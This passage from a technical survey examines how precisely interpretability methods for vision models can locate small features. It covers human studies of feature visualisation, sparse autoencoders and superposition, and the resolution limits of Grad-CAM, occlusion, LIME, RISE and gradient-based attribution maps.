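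In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing visualisations and 92% after seeing photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, there was no significant difference between people who knew about CNNs and people who didn't. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs.

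Visualisations therefore contain information about what a channel responds to. The comparison with photographs is less conclusive, because people can succeed at the task without knowing what drives the channel. If the reference photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, participants can pick out another such photograph without knowing whether the ball matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that should reward knowing the cause. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy, the patch was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy that would activate the channel more. There were five groups of 50 people, recruited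 online:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs with one sharp patch, or a mixture of photographs and visualisations | 66–67% |

Each group with references differed significantly from the group without them, but the groups with references did not differ significantly from one another. Simple rules that ignored the channel did almost as well as people with references. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object scored 63%, and so did always choosing the copy where the patch covered the more uniform area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

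*Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation separates causes from correlations, but the occlusion test found no sign that people benefit from this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, visualisations improved accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points in the first task and 7 in the second. Fel and colleagues later used the same occlusion design and found that MACO images helped people more than Fourier images, so the older Fourier method may be part of the problem.

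The patches in the 2021 experiment were 90 by 90 pixels, which is about 16% of a 224-pixel photograph and 81 times the area of a 10-by-10-pixel spot. A participant could therefore do well by knowing that a channel responds to birds' heads, without knowing that it responds to a red spot on the throat. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the patches limit how precisely they can cover what drives a unit. Smaller patches would test small features better, but they would usually change the activation less. Participants tended to be less accurate when the two copies differed less in activation, so an experiment with smaller patches would probably need many more responses.

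### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and could give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks with the first of the two tasks, in which people choose between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph. The networks ranged from Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

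People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and ConvNeXt and the ViT were slightly harder. Visualisations helped less than photographs for every network the researchers made them for. They did not make any for the ViTs, because they thought no available method was well enough justified.

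Visualisations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that such networks give clean images even without regularisation. But photographs were still much more helpful, so a recognisable visualisation is not necessarily informative.

These comparisons may favour Inception V1, since researchers developed the Fourier method mainly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network but left the other settings unchanged. Such a bias can't explain the results with photographs, which also showed no benefit from scale.

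Their most damaging result came from making the task slightly harder. In the standard version, the choice was between the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers instead used one photograph from around the 99th percentile of activation and one from the opposite end, leaving the references unchanged. Accuracy fell close to chance with visualisations as references, and it also fell sharply with photographs as references.

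This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem, since the references show only the extremes and people had to predict slightly less extreme responses. The activations tapered off smoothly towards the extremes, with no separate peak to suggest different behaviour there. A unit that was easy to interpret in the standard task was not reliably easy to interpret in the harder one.

In the bird example, a unit might respond most to photographs in which a red throat fills the frame. People who have seen the unit's visualisation may recognise those photographs but still be unable to predict how strongly it responds to an ordinary photograph in which the spot is 10 pixels wide.

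### Replacing people with automatic scores

Testing all roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with people. The two simple predictors they tried did not predict how well people did, though they had expected units to be easier to interpret if they were active in only one small part of an image, or in only a few images.

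*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes scores based on a numerical representation of the meaning of example images. Clarity measures how easy it is to see what a unit's examples have in common, and polysemanticity measures whether they contain several distinct meanings. Two other scores measure how similar concepts are and how much a set of them overlaps. User studies compared the clarity, polysemanticity and similarity scores with human judgement.

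Such scores can cover a whole network with little effort, but they measure how easy the examples are to understand, not whether those examples show what the unit responds to. Images of red-throated birds could be clear even if the unit responded to their beaks.

The main user study of VITAL has a similar limitation. Görgün and colleagues asked people how well each visualisation matched a word and the photographs that most activated the unit, and what they thought it showed. These questions test whether an image is recognisable and resembles certain photographs, which is close to what VITAL optimises. They also report that VITAL performed best in another study using the earlier protocol, in which participants choose between options. None of these studies tested whether people could predict the effect of changing a detail a few pixels wide.

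### Visualisations as names for units

Defenders of feature visualisation usually say it was never meant to work alone. *Feature Visualization* describes it as a building block that needs additional tools. Geirhos and colleagues recount that Olah and others later paired each neuron's activation with a picture of what the neuron detects, and called the result a semantic dictionary. The visualisation then serves as a name for the unit. A picture of red blobs among feathers is easier to remember than a channel number and, unlike the number, suggests what to test.

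The criticisms above are weaker against this use. An aeroplane icon on a road sign shares few edges or textures with a photograph of an aeroplane, yet people know what it refers to. A name also doesn't have to meet the theorem's requirement of predicting the unit's response to every image. Researchers can get evidence about what the unit does from other tests. For a channel they have named "red spot", they could examine photographs spanning its full range of activation, and they could repaint the spot in photographs of red-throated birds and measure how much the channel's activation changes.

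Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and only alongside other methods, such as looking at example photographs. They add that example photographs also have weaknesses, since two units can have the same top five or ten photographs and behave differently on others.

For small features, this defence catches wrong names better than incomplete ones. If the "red spot" channel really responds to beaks, repainting the spot will have little effect and the researchers will discover their mistake. But if the channel responds to both the spot and fine barring on the feathers, and the regularisers have removed the barring from its visualisation, repainting the spot will lower the activation and appear to confirm the name. The researchers will then have no reason to test the barring.

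## Is a single unit the right thing to visualise?

When researchers name a channel "red spot" and test the name by repainting photographs, they assume that one channel is the right part of the network to study. But a network might spread one feature over many channels and use each channel for several features. Even a perfectly sharp picture of a single channel could then miss the feature behind a decision.

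### Random combinations of units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave an early reason to doubt that single units are special. Let φ(x) be the list of activations in one layer for an image x. The images that most activate unit i are those that maximise φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The researchers replaced eᵢ with a list of random weights, v, and found the images that maximise

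φ(x) · v

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions in a layer's activation space. They used handwritten digits and, with AlexNet, ImageNet photographs. The top images for a random direction had as much in common with each other as those for a single unit. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the layer's activations as a whole carry the meaning, rather than the individual units.

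The evidence is a few rows of images judged by eye. If a layer gives similar photographs similar activations, the photographs farthest along almost any direction in its activation space will tend to resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work in which single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. So units are probably somewhat special, but the resemblance among a unit's top images is weak evidence that the unit stands for one feature.

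### More features than units

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated patterns. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit whose optimised image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image the optimisation started from. One explanation, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), is that networks spread features over several units, so a feature corresponds to a direction (a weighted combination of units).

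Directions can overlap, so a network can represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks trained on artificial data, such as one that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network could store all five when the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent.

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three bird features as directions: a red spot as (1, 0), barred feathers as (0, 1) and a hooked beak as (0.8, 0.6). The next layer reads out a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

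| Present in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Spot reading | Barring reading | Beak reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red spot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Barred feathers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hooked beak | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Red spot and barred feathers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The highest reading identifies the right feature when only one is present, but when the spot and the barring occur together, the highest reading is for a beak that isn't there. A visualisation of unit 1 would tend to combine a red spot with a hooked beak, and neither unit's visualisation would show the beak alone. Even a visualisation of the beak's direction could include the spot and the barring, because both raise the beak reading.

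*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that polysemantic units do not prove superposition. A layer with two units could store only two features, along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), and unit 1 would still respond to both.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover such directions from a layer's activations. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to ViTs, the activations h at one position go through two steps:

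f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

The encoder multiplies the activations by a learned matrix, W_enc, adds an offset, c, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU). This gives the sparse code f, which is longer than h but consists mostly of zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activations. Each entry of the code has its own direction, a column of W_dec, which the decoder adds in proportion to the entry's value. Training minimises

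‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total activity of the code. A larger λ gives a sparser code and usually a worse reconstruction.

In the bird example, an entry with encoder weights (1, 1) and an offset of −1 would have the value 0.4 for the beak alone and zero for the spot or the barring alone. Researchers could then study this entry instead of either unit. But when the spot and the barring occur together, the activations (1, 1) also equal 1.25 times the beak direction plus 0.25 times the barring direction. Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the values in the wrong code add up to 1.5 and those in the right code to 2, so the loss is lower for the wrong code. Sparse autoencoders therefore work best for features that rarely occur together, unlike the markings of a single bird species.

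### Missing curves in Inception V1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of Inception V1. Earlier researchers had found units in this network that each detect curves of a certain orientation, but some orientations had no unit. Gorton measured how the code entries responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some entries closely matched the known units, while others responded to the missing orientations. The network represented curves at those orientations in combinations of units, so nobody could have found them by visualising one unit at a time.

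Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the entry for both was a mistake by the autoencoder. Heavier sparsity penalties weakened that entry and strengthened the two single-curve entries, which supports the suspicion.

Gorton also checked entries against photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of activation, not just the most activating ones. But Gorton presents selected examples and does not test whether the new entries affect classification. The autoencoders for two of the layers covered only one of several parallel branches. Gorton later found that many features extend across branches, so these autoencoders probably missed some features.

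### Where a token's content comes from

In a ViT, researchers can compute a separate code for each patch token. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that most studies instead use one representation of the whole image, which discards location. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder, PatchSAE, on a CLIP ViT with a 14 by 14 grid of patches. PatchSAE turns the 768 numbers in each token into a code with 49,152 entries.

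One of these entries could respond to something much smaller than a patch, such as the red spot. But it has only one value per token, so a map of its activity can't locate the spot more precisely than a 16-pixel patch.

The map can also point to the wrong patch, because attention brings in content from elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an entry they named "Despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere drove the activation. They used an attribution method to trace each entry's activation back to the input patches, then tested the result by adding patches to a blank image. The activation recovered faster when they added patches in order of attributed importance than when they started with the patches where the entry was most active.

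Han and colleagues also inspected 100 entries in each layer by hand. Entries whose location differed from their cause were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% of those inspected in layer 22 of 24. According to *VisualScratchpad* (2026), the early layers of this type of model represent colours and simple textures, much as in a CNN. Early layers are therefore a better place to look for small features, but an entry found there is many steps away from the decision.

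### Does changing an entry change the classification?

Stevens and colleagues test an entry by changing its value and running the rest of the model. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction would also introduce the autoencoder's errors, so they add the error h − ĥ back. The edited activations are

h′ = h + W_dec(f′ − f)

where f′ is the changed code. They report that changing entries for bird markings altered the predicted species in predictable ways. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions. Showing that a red spot in the photograph is what activates such an entry would still require editing the photograph. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that tests on vision models often need images in which only one attribute changes.

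Lim and colleagues switched off the entries that were most often active for each class. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply, whereas switching off the same number of random entries had little effect until the number was large. Random entries are a weak baseline, though, because most entries are zero for any given image and switching them off changes nothing. The ranking also favours large features because it counts the patches in which an entry is active, so a spot in two patches would count for much less than grass in a hundred. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* instead uses an entry's highest value over all patches, which suits small features better.

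Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, separated local entries from global ones. They cropped each image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, and compared each entry's activity over the shared area. Local entries stayed with the same image content, while global ones moved unpredictably. They then removed one group at a time from CLIP's tokens and trained a new linear classifier on the rest, with these ImageNet accuracies:

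| CLIP model | Nothing removed | Local entries removed | Global entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% |

The smallest model apparently needs its local entries, but the model with the largest input images did better without them. That model may still use local features when it classifies images, because the test used new classifiers that learned from whatever entries remained. The test therefore shows what information is available rather than what an existing classifier uses. A local entry also need not represent a small feature, since it could respond to a wide area of background.

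Even when an entry affects the output, it may be hard to tell what it represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found entries that were active in nearly the same patches but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. They changed one entry at a time and used a pretrained decoder to turn the edited tokens back into an image. Changing an entry that was active on birds' pale tails made the tail whiter, which suggested that the entry represented colour rather than pose.

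To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues had a GPT-5.6 model choose which of two similar photographs would activate an entry more. In tests using bird photographs and DINOv3, a ViT trained without labels, the GPT model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the most activating photographs. Adding the least activating ones raised this to 73.0%, and adding the edited images raised it to 74.8%. Edits to patch entries changed the entries' activity in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder may also invent details, as learned priors can in feature visualisation.

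### Concepts cut from images

Other methods look for concepts in segments of photographs from one class. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduces ACE, which divides each photograph into superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels) at three levels of detail. ACE then groups segments that produce similar activations and estimates how much each group matters for the class. The paper notes that some segments are meaningless or contain several things at once.

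The finest segmentation limits how small a concept can be. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool that uses ACE, cuts each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments by default. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 80 segments average 627 pixels each, or about 25 by 25. The red spot would fill about a sixth of a segment that size. It might get its own segment if its colour stood out, but otherwise the method would group it with the surrounding feathers.

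Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced CRAFT, which works with image crops and expresses their activations as sums of a few concepts. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that CRAFT can split concepts into sub-concepts and use any attribution method to map them onto the image.

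These maps may be finer than the crops, but they can't separate features that the crops always show together. In a crop 64 pixels wide, the red spot would cover 2.4% of the area. If every crop with the spot also contained the throat feathers, the method could not identify the spot as a separate concept. Smaller crops would help, but they would also remove the surroundings that the network normally uses to interpret a detail.

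### Unstable entries and missing detail

Sparse autoencoders have no crop size, but their entries depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that, for language models, training runs that differed only in their random starting weights produced different sets of entries. If the same is true for vision models, one run may produce an entry for the red spot when another doesn't, so a missing entry is weak evidence about the classifier. Some entries do seem stable, since Gorton found counterparts of the same three curve entries in autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties.

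Ro and colleagues note that entries become more fine-grained as the code grows. An entry for red markings might split into one for red throats and another for red wings. This could help to isolate a small feature, but no particular length is correct, and a longer code may spread an effect that was clear for one entry over many.

Entries can also divide an object spatially. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that neighbouring patches of one object often activate different entries. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports similar fragmentation. Mencattini and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that treats each token separately. Their alternative divides the code into a smooth part, which neighbouring patches tend to share, and a part for local details.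 On DINOv2 activations, one version raised a score for matching labelled regions from 57.5 to 65.4.

The smoother code reconstructed the activations less well, mostly at high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid variation across the grid of patches. At the highest frequency, the signal alternates from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts do not occur at such frequencies. That may be true of grass or a ceiling, but a red spot confined to one patch would have much of its signal there, and a test based on labelled regions would hardly detect its loss.

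Ordinary sparse autoencoders lose information as well. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), the best one explained 81% of the variance in the activations of a small DINOv2 model. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with PatchSAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.8%. The missing information could include small features, because a detail that affects one token out of 196 contributes little to the average loss. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, which keeps any such detail in the model but leaves it unexplained.

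For the bird, researchers could replace every token with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check whether the logit for the red-throated species falls. If it does, they could add the reconstruction error back only to the tokens over the throat. If this raises the logit more than doing the same for an equal number of tokens elsewhere, that would suggest the autoencoder left out something the network uses at the throat.

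## What is the smallest detail an attribution map can locate?

Adding the reconstruction error back over the throat helps only if someone already suspects that the throat matters. An attribution map should show which region matters without that hint. Its precision depends on the grid on which the method computes its scores and on how much of the photograph affects each score.

### Class activation maps

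*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation maps for CNNs that, like ResNet-50, average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and compute each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k at row i and column j, wₖ the channel's weight for the class, and Z the number of positions. Apart from a constant, the logit is

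y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]

The second form adds the same terms in a different order. The bracketed part is proportional to what one position contributes to the logit, and the map plots this value for every position.

Many networks don't end this way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore replaced the weights with derivatives, which exist for any network. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the logit over each channel and then adds up the weighted channels:

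αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. If the bird's red spot mainly lowered the logit of the plain-throated species, the map for the red-throated species could omit it. For ResNet-50, αₖ equals wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the original class activation map, rescaled and with negative values set to zero.

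Each cell of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, more than ten times the area of the red spot. The spot lies wholly within one cell in only about half of its possible positions. If the tip of the beak falls in the same cell, the map has a single number for both. The network may well represent them separately, because the layer has 2,048 channels at each position, but Grad-CAM sums all the channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 gives a finer grid, 14 by 14 cells of 256 pixels each.

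Published heatmaps rarely show these cells because upsampling blurs the boundaries between them. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, makes each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cell scores. If one cell has a score of 1 and all the others 0, the enlarged map is brightest at the centre of that cell and fades smoothly to zero 32 pixels to either side. The map would look the same whether the cell contained a spot in its corner, a spot in its middle or barring throughout. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the brightest point of the map always lies at one of the 49 cell centres. Even in the right cell, that point can be 16 pixels from the middle of the spot.

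The practice is still common. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) makes heatmaps for verbal concepts from the 7 by 7 grid of a CLIP ResNet-50 and enlarges them in this way. One test used photographs of indigo buntings, with "blue-gray body" as a correct concept and "red face" as a wrong one. It reduced the bird's outline to the same grid, then measured how much of each heatmap fell on the bird. The test can confirm that a concept's heatmap falls on the bird, but not that the heatmap for a face concept falls on the face.

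### Does the evidence lie beneath the cell?

An enlarged map can also mislead because a cell's evidence may come from far outside the pixels beneath it. In an example from *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022), a CNN with a receptive field of 200 pixels, a total stride of 8 and no padding (extra pixels added around the border) turns a 224-pixel photograph into 4 by 4 cells. Each cell can draw on a region of 200 by 200 pixels, or about 80% of the photograph's area. Even the regions of two cells in opposite corners of the grid share 77% of their area. ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field, at 483 pixels, is wider than the photograph.

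In practice, the centre of the receptive field usually matters most, as Luo and colleagues found. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) reached a similar conclusion by replacing each 16-by-16-pixel patch of an image with patches from other images that had the most similar CNN features. The replacements matched reasonably well at the centre of the receptive field, although the field was much larger than the patch. These results partly justify reading a class activation map as a rough guide to location, at least in the shallower networks of that time.

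In newer and deeper networks, a cell can respond mainly to an area other than the one beneath it. *FAME* (2026) examined three face recognition CNNs. In the shallowest, IResNet34, each cell responded mainly to the area beneath it, but in IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells in the top row drew on the centre of the face instead. This finding comes from FAME's own attribution method rather than a direct measurement, but it fits the wide receptive fields of these networks.

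Transformers with linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary self-attention, provide another example. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, and to Swin-B. Grad-CAM's brightest point almost always fell within a box around the object for Swin-B, but often fell outside it for EfficientViT. A coarse grid can't explain the difference, because both networks end in a 7 by 7 grid. The researchers attribute it to linear attention giving every cell access to the whole image. They also found that activity in the last layer varied much less from place to place in EfficientViT than in Swin-B.

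The averaging in Grad-CAM causes a separate error. Suppose red at the throat raises a network's logit for a species and red anywhere else slightly lowers it. The logit's derivative with respect to a "red" channel might be +3 in the throat cell and −0.1 in each of the other 48 cells. Grad-CAM weights the channel by the average, (3 − 4.8)/49 or about −0.04, so red at the throat lowers the map's score there even though it raised the logit.

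Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated a related failure in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They removed the last max pooling step from VGG-16, so that the next layer received the full 14 by 14 grid, then permanently set to zero all the weights that connected the grid's bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. The upper rows can draw on pixels some way below them, but the researchers calculated that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the photograph, couldn't affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% without the zeroed weights.

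They then gave it images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable strip. They measured the strip's share of each heatmap by dividing the square root of the sum of squared scores in the strip by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 23% on composites of two photographs and 22% on generated images. An even map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the usable part, but every score in the strip was false because the network could not use anything there. Most of the variants they tested did similarly or worse.

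HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of the channel's average derivative, highlighted nothing in the strip. But it also left the bottom 61% of the photograph blank, although the network could use more than half of that area. The pixels there affected the output through cells higher up, and HiResCAM showed their contribution over those cells.

For the last layer of ResNet-50, the derivative is the same at every position of a channel, so averaging it over positions loses no information. Before the ReLU, the map divides the logit exactly among the 49 cells. But a cell's score can be correct for the cell and still be wrong for the pixels beneath it, as HiResCAM's blank area shows.

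Earlier layers have smaller cells and narrower receptive fields, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM is much less specific to the class when it uses them. Methods built for finer maps, such as LayerCAM, therefore change the weighting as well as the layer.

### Hiding parts of the photograph

Perturbation methods don't depend on the network's internal grid. They hide part of the photograph, run the network again and record how the output changes. The simplest is occlusion, which slides a grey or black window across the photograph and gives each position p the score

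E(p) = y(x) − y(x with the window at p covered)

For a photograph n pixels wide, a window w pixels wide and a step of s pixels, this takes

(⌊(n − w)/s⌋ + 1)²

runs of the network, where the brackets mean rounding down. A 32-pixel window takes 49 runs with a step of 32 pixels and 625 with a step of 8. A 10-pixel window takes 11,664 runs with a step of 2 and 46,225 with a step of 1.

A smaller step spaces the scores more closely but doesn't reduce the blur, which depends on the size of the window. A 32-pixel window moved one pixel at a time covers at least part of the red spot at 41 positions along a row, and all of it at 23, so the score would have a plateau more than twice as wide as the spot. Reducing the step beyond a certain point only traces the plateau more smoothly, and each halving quadruples the computation.

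A smaller window reduces the blur but can miss features the network uses. Suppose the logit is 8 if the network finds either the red spot or a wing bar, and 3 if it finds neither. Covering only one of them leaves the logit at 8, so occlusion with a small window gives both a score of zero. Only a window large enough to cover both lowers the logit, and it can't show which part of the covered area mattered. Such redundancy is plausible, since Carter and colleagues found that one image can contain several separate sets of pixels, each sufficient for a confident decision.

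Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps look very similar to occlusion maps and take far less computation. The similarity is evidence that Grad-CAM highlights the right region, but only weak evidence that it can locate small details, because the maps could also look similar if both methods were too coarse to separate the spot from the beak.

LIME hides several parts at once. It divides the photograph into superpixels, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear formula to the results:

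y ≈ b + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if not, b is a constant, and wⱼ is the importance of superpixel j. Hiding parts together lets the fit give weight to parts that are redundant with each other. In the example above, if each part is visible half of the time and all samples count equally, the spot raises the logit by 5 when the wing bar is hidden and by 0 when it is visible. The fit therefore gives the spot and the wing bar a weight of 2.5 each.

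LIME can't locate anything smaller than a superpixel. If it divides a 224-pixel photograph into 50 superpixels, they average about 1,000 pixels each, almost the same as a Grad-CAM cell. A strongly coloured spot on a bird may get its own superpixel, but a faint one will probably share one with the feathers around it. LIME's maps have crisp edges that follow the outlines of objects, but these edges come from the segmentation, which is based on the photograph's colours and doesn't use the classifier.

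RISE replaces the superpixels with random masks. It makes thousands of coarse black-and-white grids, enlarges them to the size of the photograph, and runs the network on each masked copy. The score of pixel p is

M(p) = 1/(N · E[M]) Σᵢ F(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

where N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(p) is 1 where mask i leaves the pixel visible and 0 where it hides it, E[M] is the average value of the masks, and F is the probability of the class for the masked photograph. The score is roughly the average probability over the masks that leave p visible. If the masks start as grids of 7 by 7, their blocks are about 32 pixels wide, so a 10-pixel spot nearly always appears or disappears together with its surroundings.

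Finer masks would separate the spot from its surroundings, but then random variation becomes a problem. Suppose the probability varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2, and showing rather than hiding the spot raises the probability by 0.01. If each pixel is visible in half of the masks, reducing the standard error to a third of this difference takes about 14,400 masks. An effect half that size would take four times as many. With too few masks, the map contains random blotches, which can look convincing once the software stretches the scores over the full colour range.

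All three methods also have to replace the parts of the image they hide. A grey window or a black block can create false edges, like the seams in Burgert and colleagues' shuffled photographs.

### One score per pixel

A saliency map scores each pixel by |∂y/∂x|, so it has the same resolution as the input image. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability* that these derivatives are often noisy and can give high scores to irrelevant pixels. Some of the noise comes from strides and pooling layers, which also disturb feature visualisation.

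Noise is not the only limitation. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate another, called saturation, with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Let x be the redness of the throat spot, with a value of 2 in the photograph. The derivative there is zero, since slightly more or less red makes no difference, so the saliency map leaves out the spot. Removing the redness altogether would nevertheless lower the output from 1 to 0.

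Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and changing it gradually into the photograph. It averages the derivative over the whole path and multiplies the result by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, the full effect of the redness. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline.

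The choice of baseline can hide a small feature. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel in the photograph a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, however much the network depends on that pixel. If a black eye stripe identified the species, any credit would have to go to the lighter feathers around it. Nielsen and colleagues list random and average values as other possible baselines, but pixels that match those baselines also score zero. The method also needs a derivative for each step along the path, and too few steps make the integral inaccurate.

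SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added. It averages over similar photographs rather than neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't blur the map in the ordinary sense. But if the added noise is much stronger than a faint pattern in the feathers, the network may no longer respond to that pattern, and the average will leave it out. Some implementations average the signed derivatives, which removes noise that keeps changing sign, while others average their sizes, which keeps it. If the derivative at a pixel is +1 for half of the noisy copies and −1 for the rest, the signed average is 0 and the average size is 1.

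Even without noise, a separate score for each pixel doesn't guarantee that the high scores fall on the feature. A derivative measures the effect of changing one pixel while all the others stay the same, but a feature is usually a relation between pixels. Suppose a network detects the red spot by adding up the squared differences in redness between neighbouring pixels. Inside a uniform spot, the differences are zero, and so are the derivatives. In a spot of 10 by 10 pixels, the 64 pixels in the middle would get no score, while the 36 along its inner edge and the 40 plain pixels that touch it from outside would. The map would be an outline with more pixels outside the spot than in it. It would show the derivatives accurately but give little idea of what happens if someone paints over the spot.

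The scores of neighbouring pixels are not independent. In a CNN, the derivatives for two adjacent pixels pass back through many of the same late-layer cells, so a strong response to a bird's beak can also raise the derivatives for its throat.

### Patches, attention and relevance in transformers

A method that scores the tokens of a ViT with 16-pixel patches produces only a 14-by-14 grid of scores for the photograph, and the red spot usually straddles two or four patches. Han and colleagues showed that a late-layer token can also be active because of something elsewhere in the image.

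Gradients can go below the level of the patch. If p contains the patch's 768 colour values, t is its token and E is the learned matrix that produces the token from the colour values, then

∂y/∂p = Eᵀ · ∂y/∂t

The map can therefore vary within a patch. It can also change abruptly at a patch boundary, even if the photograph doesn't, because the pixels on either side get their scores from different tokens. Nishankar and colleagues saw fine texture in gradient maps for Swin that aligned with the attention windows, though they report this as an impression, not a measurement.

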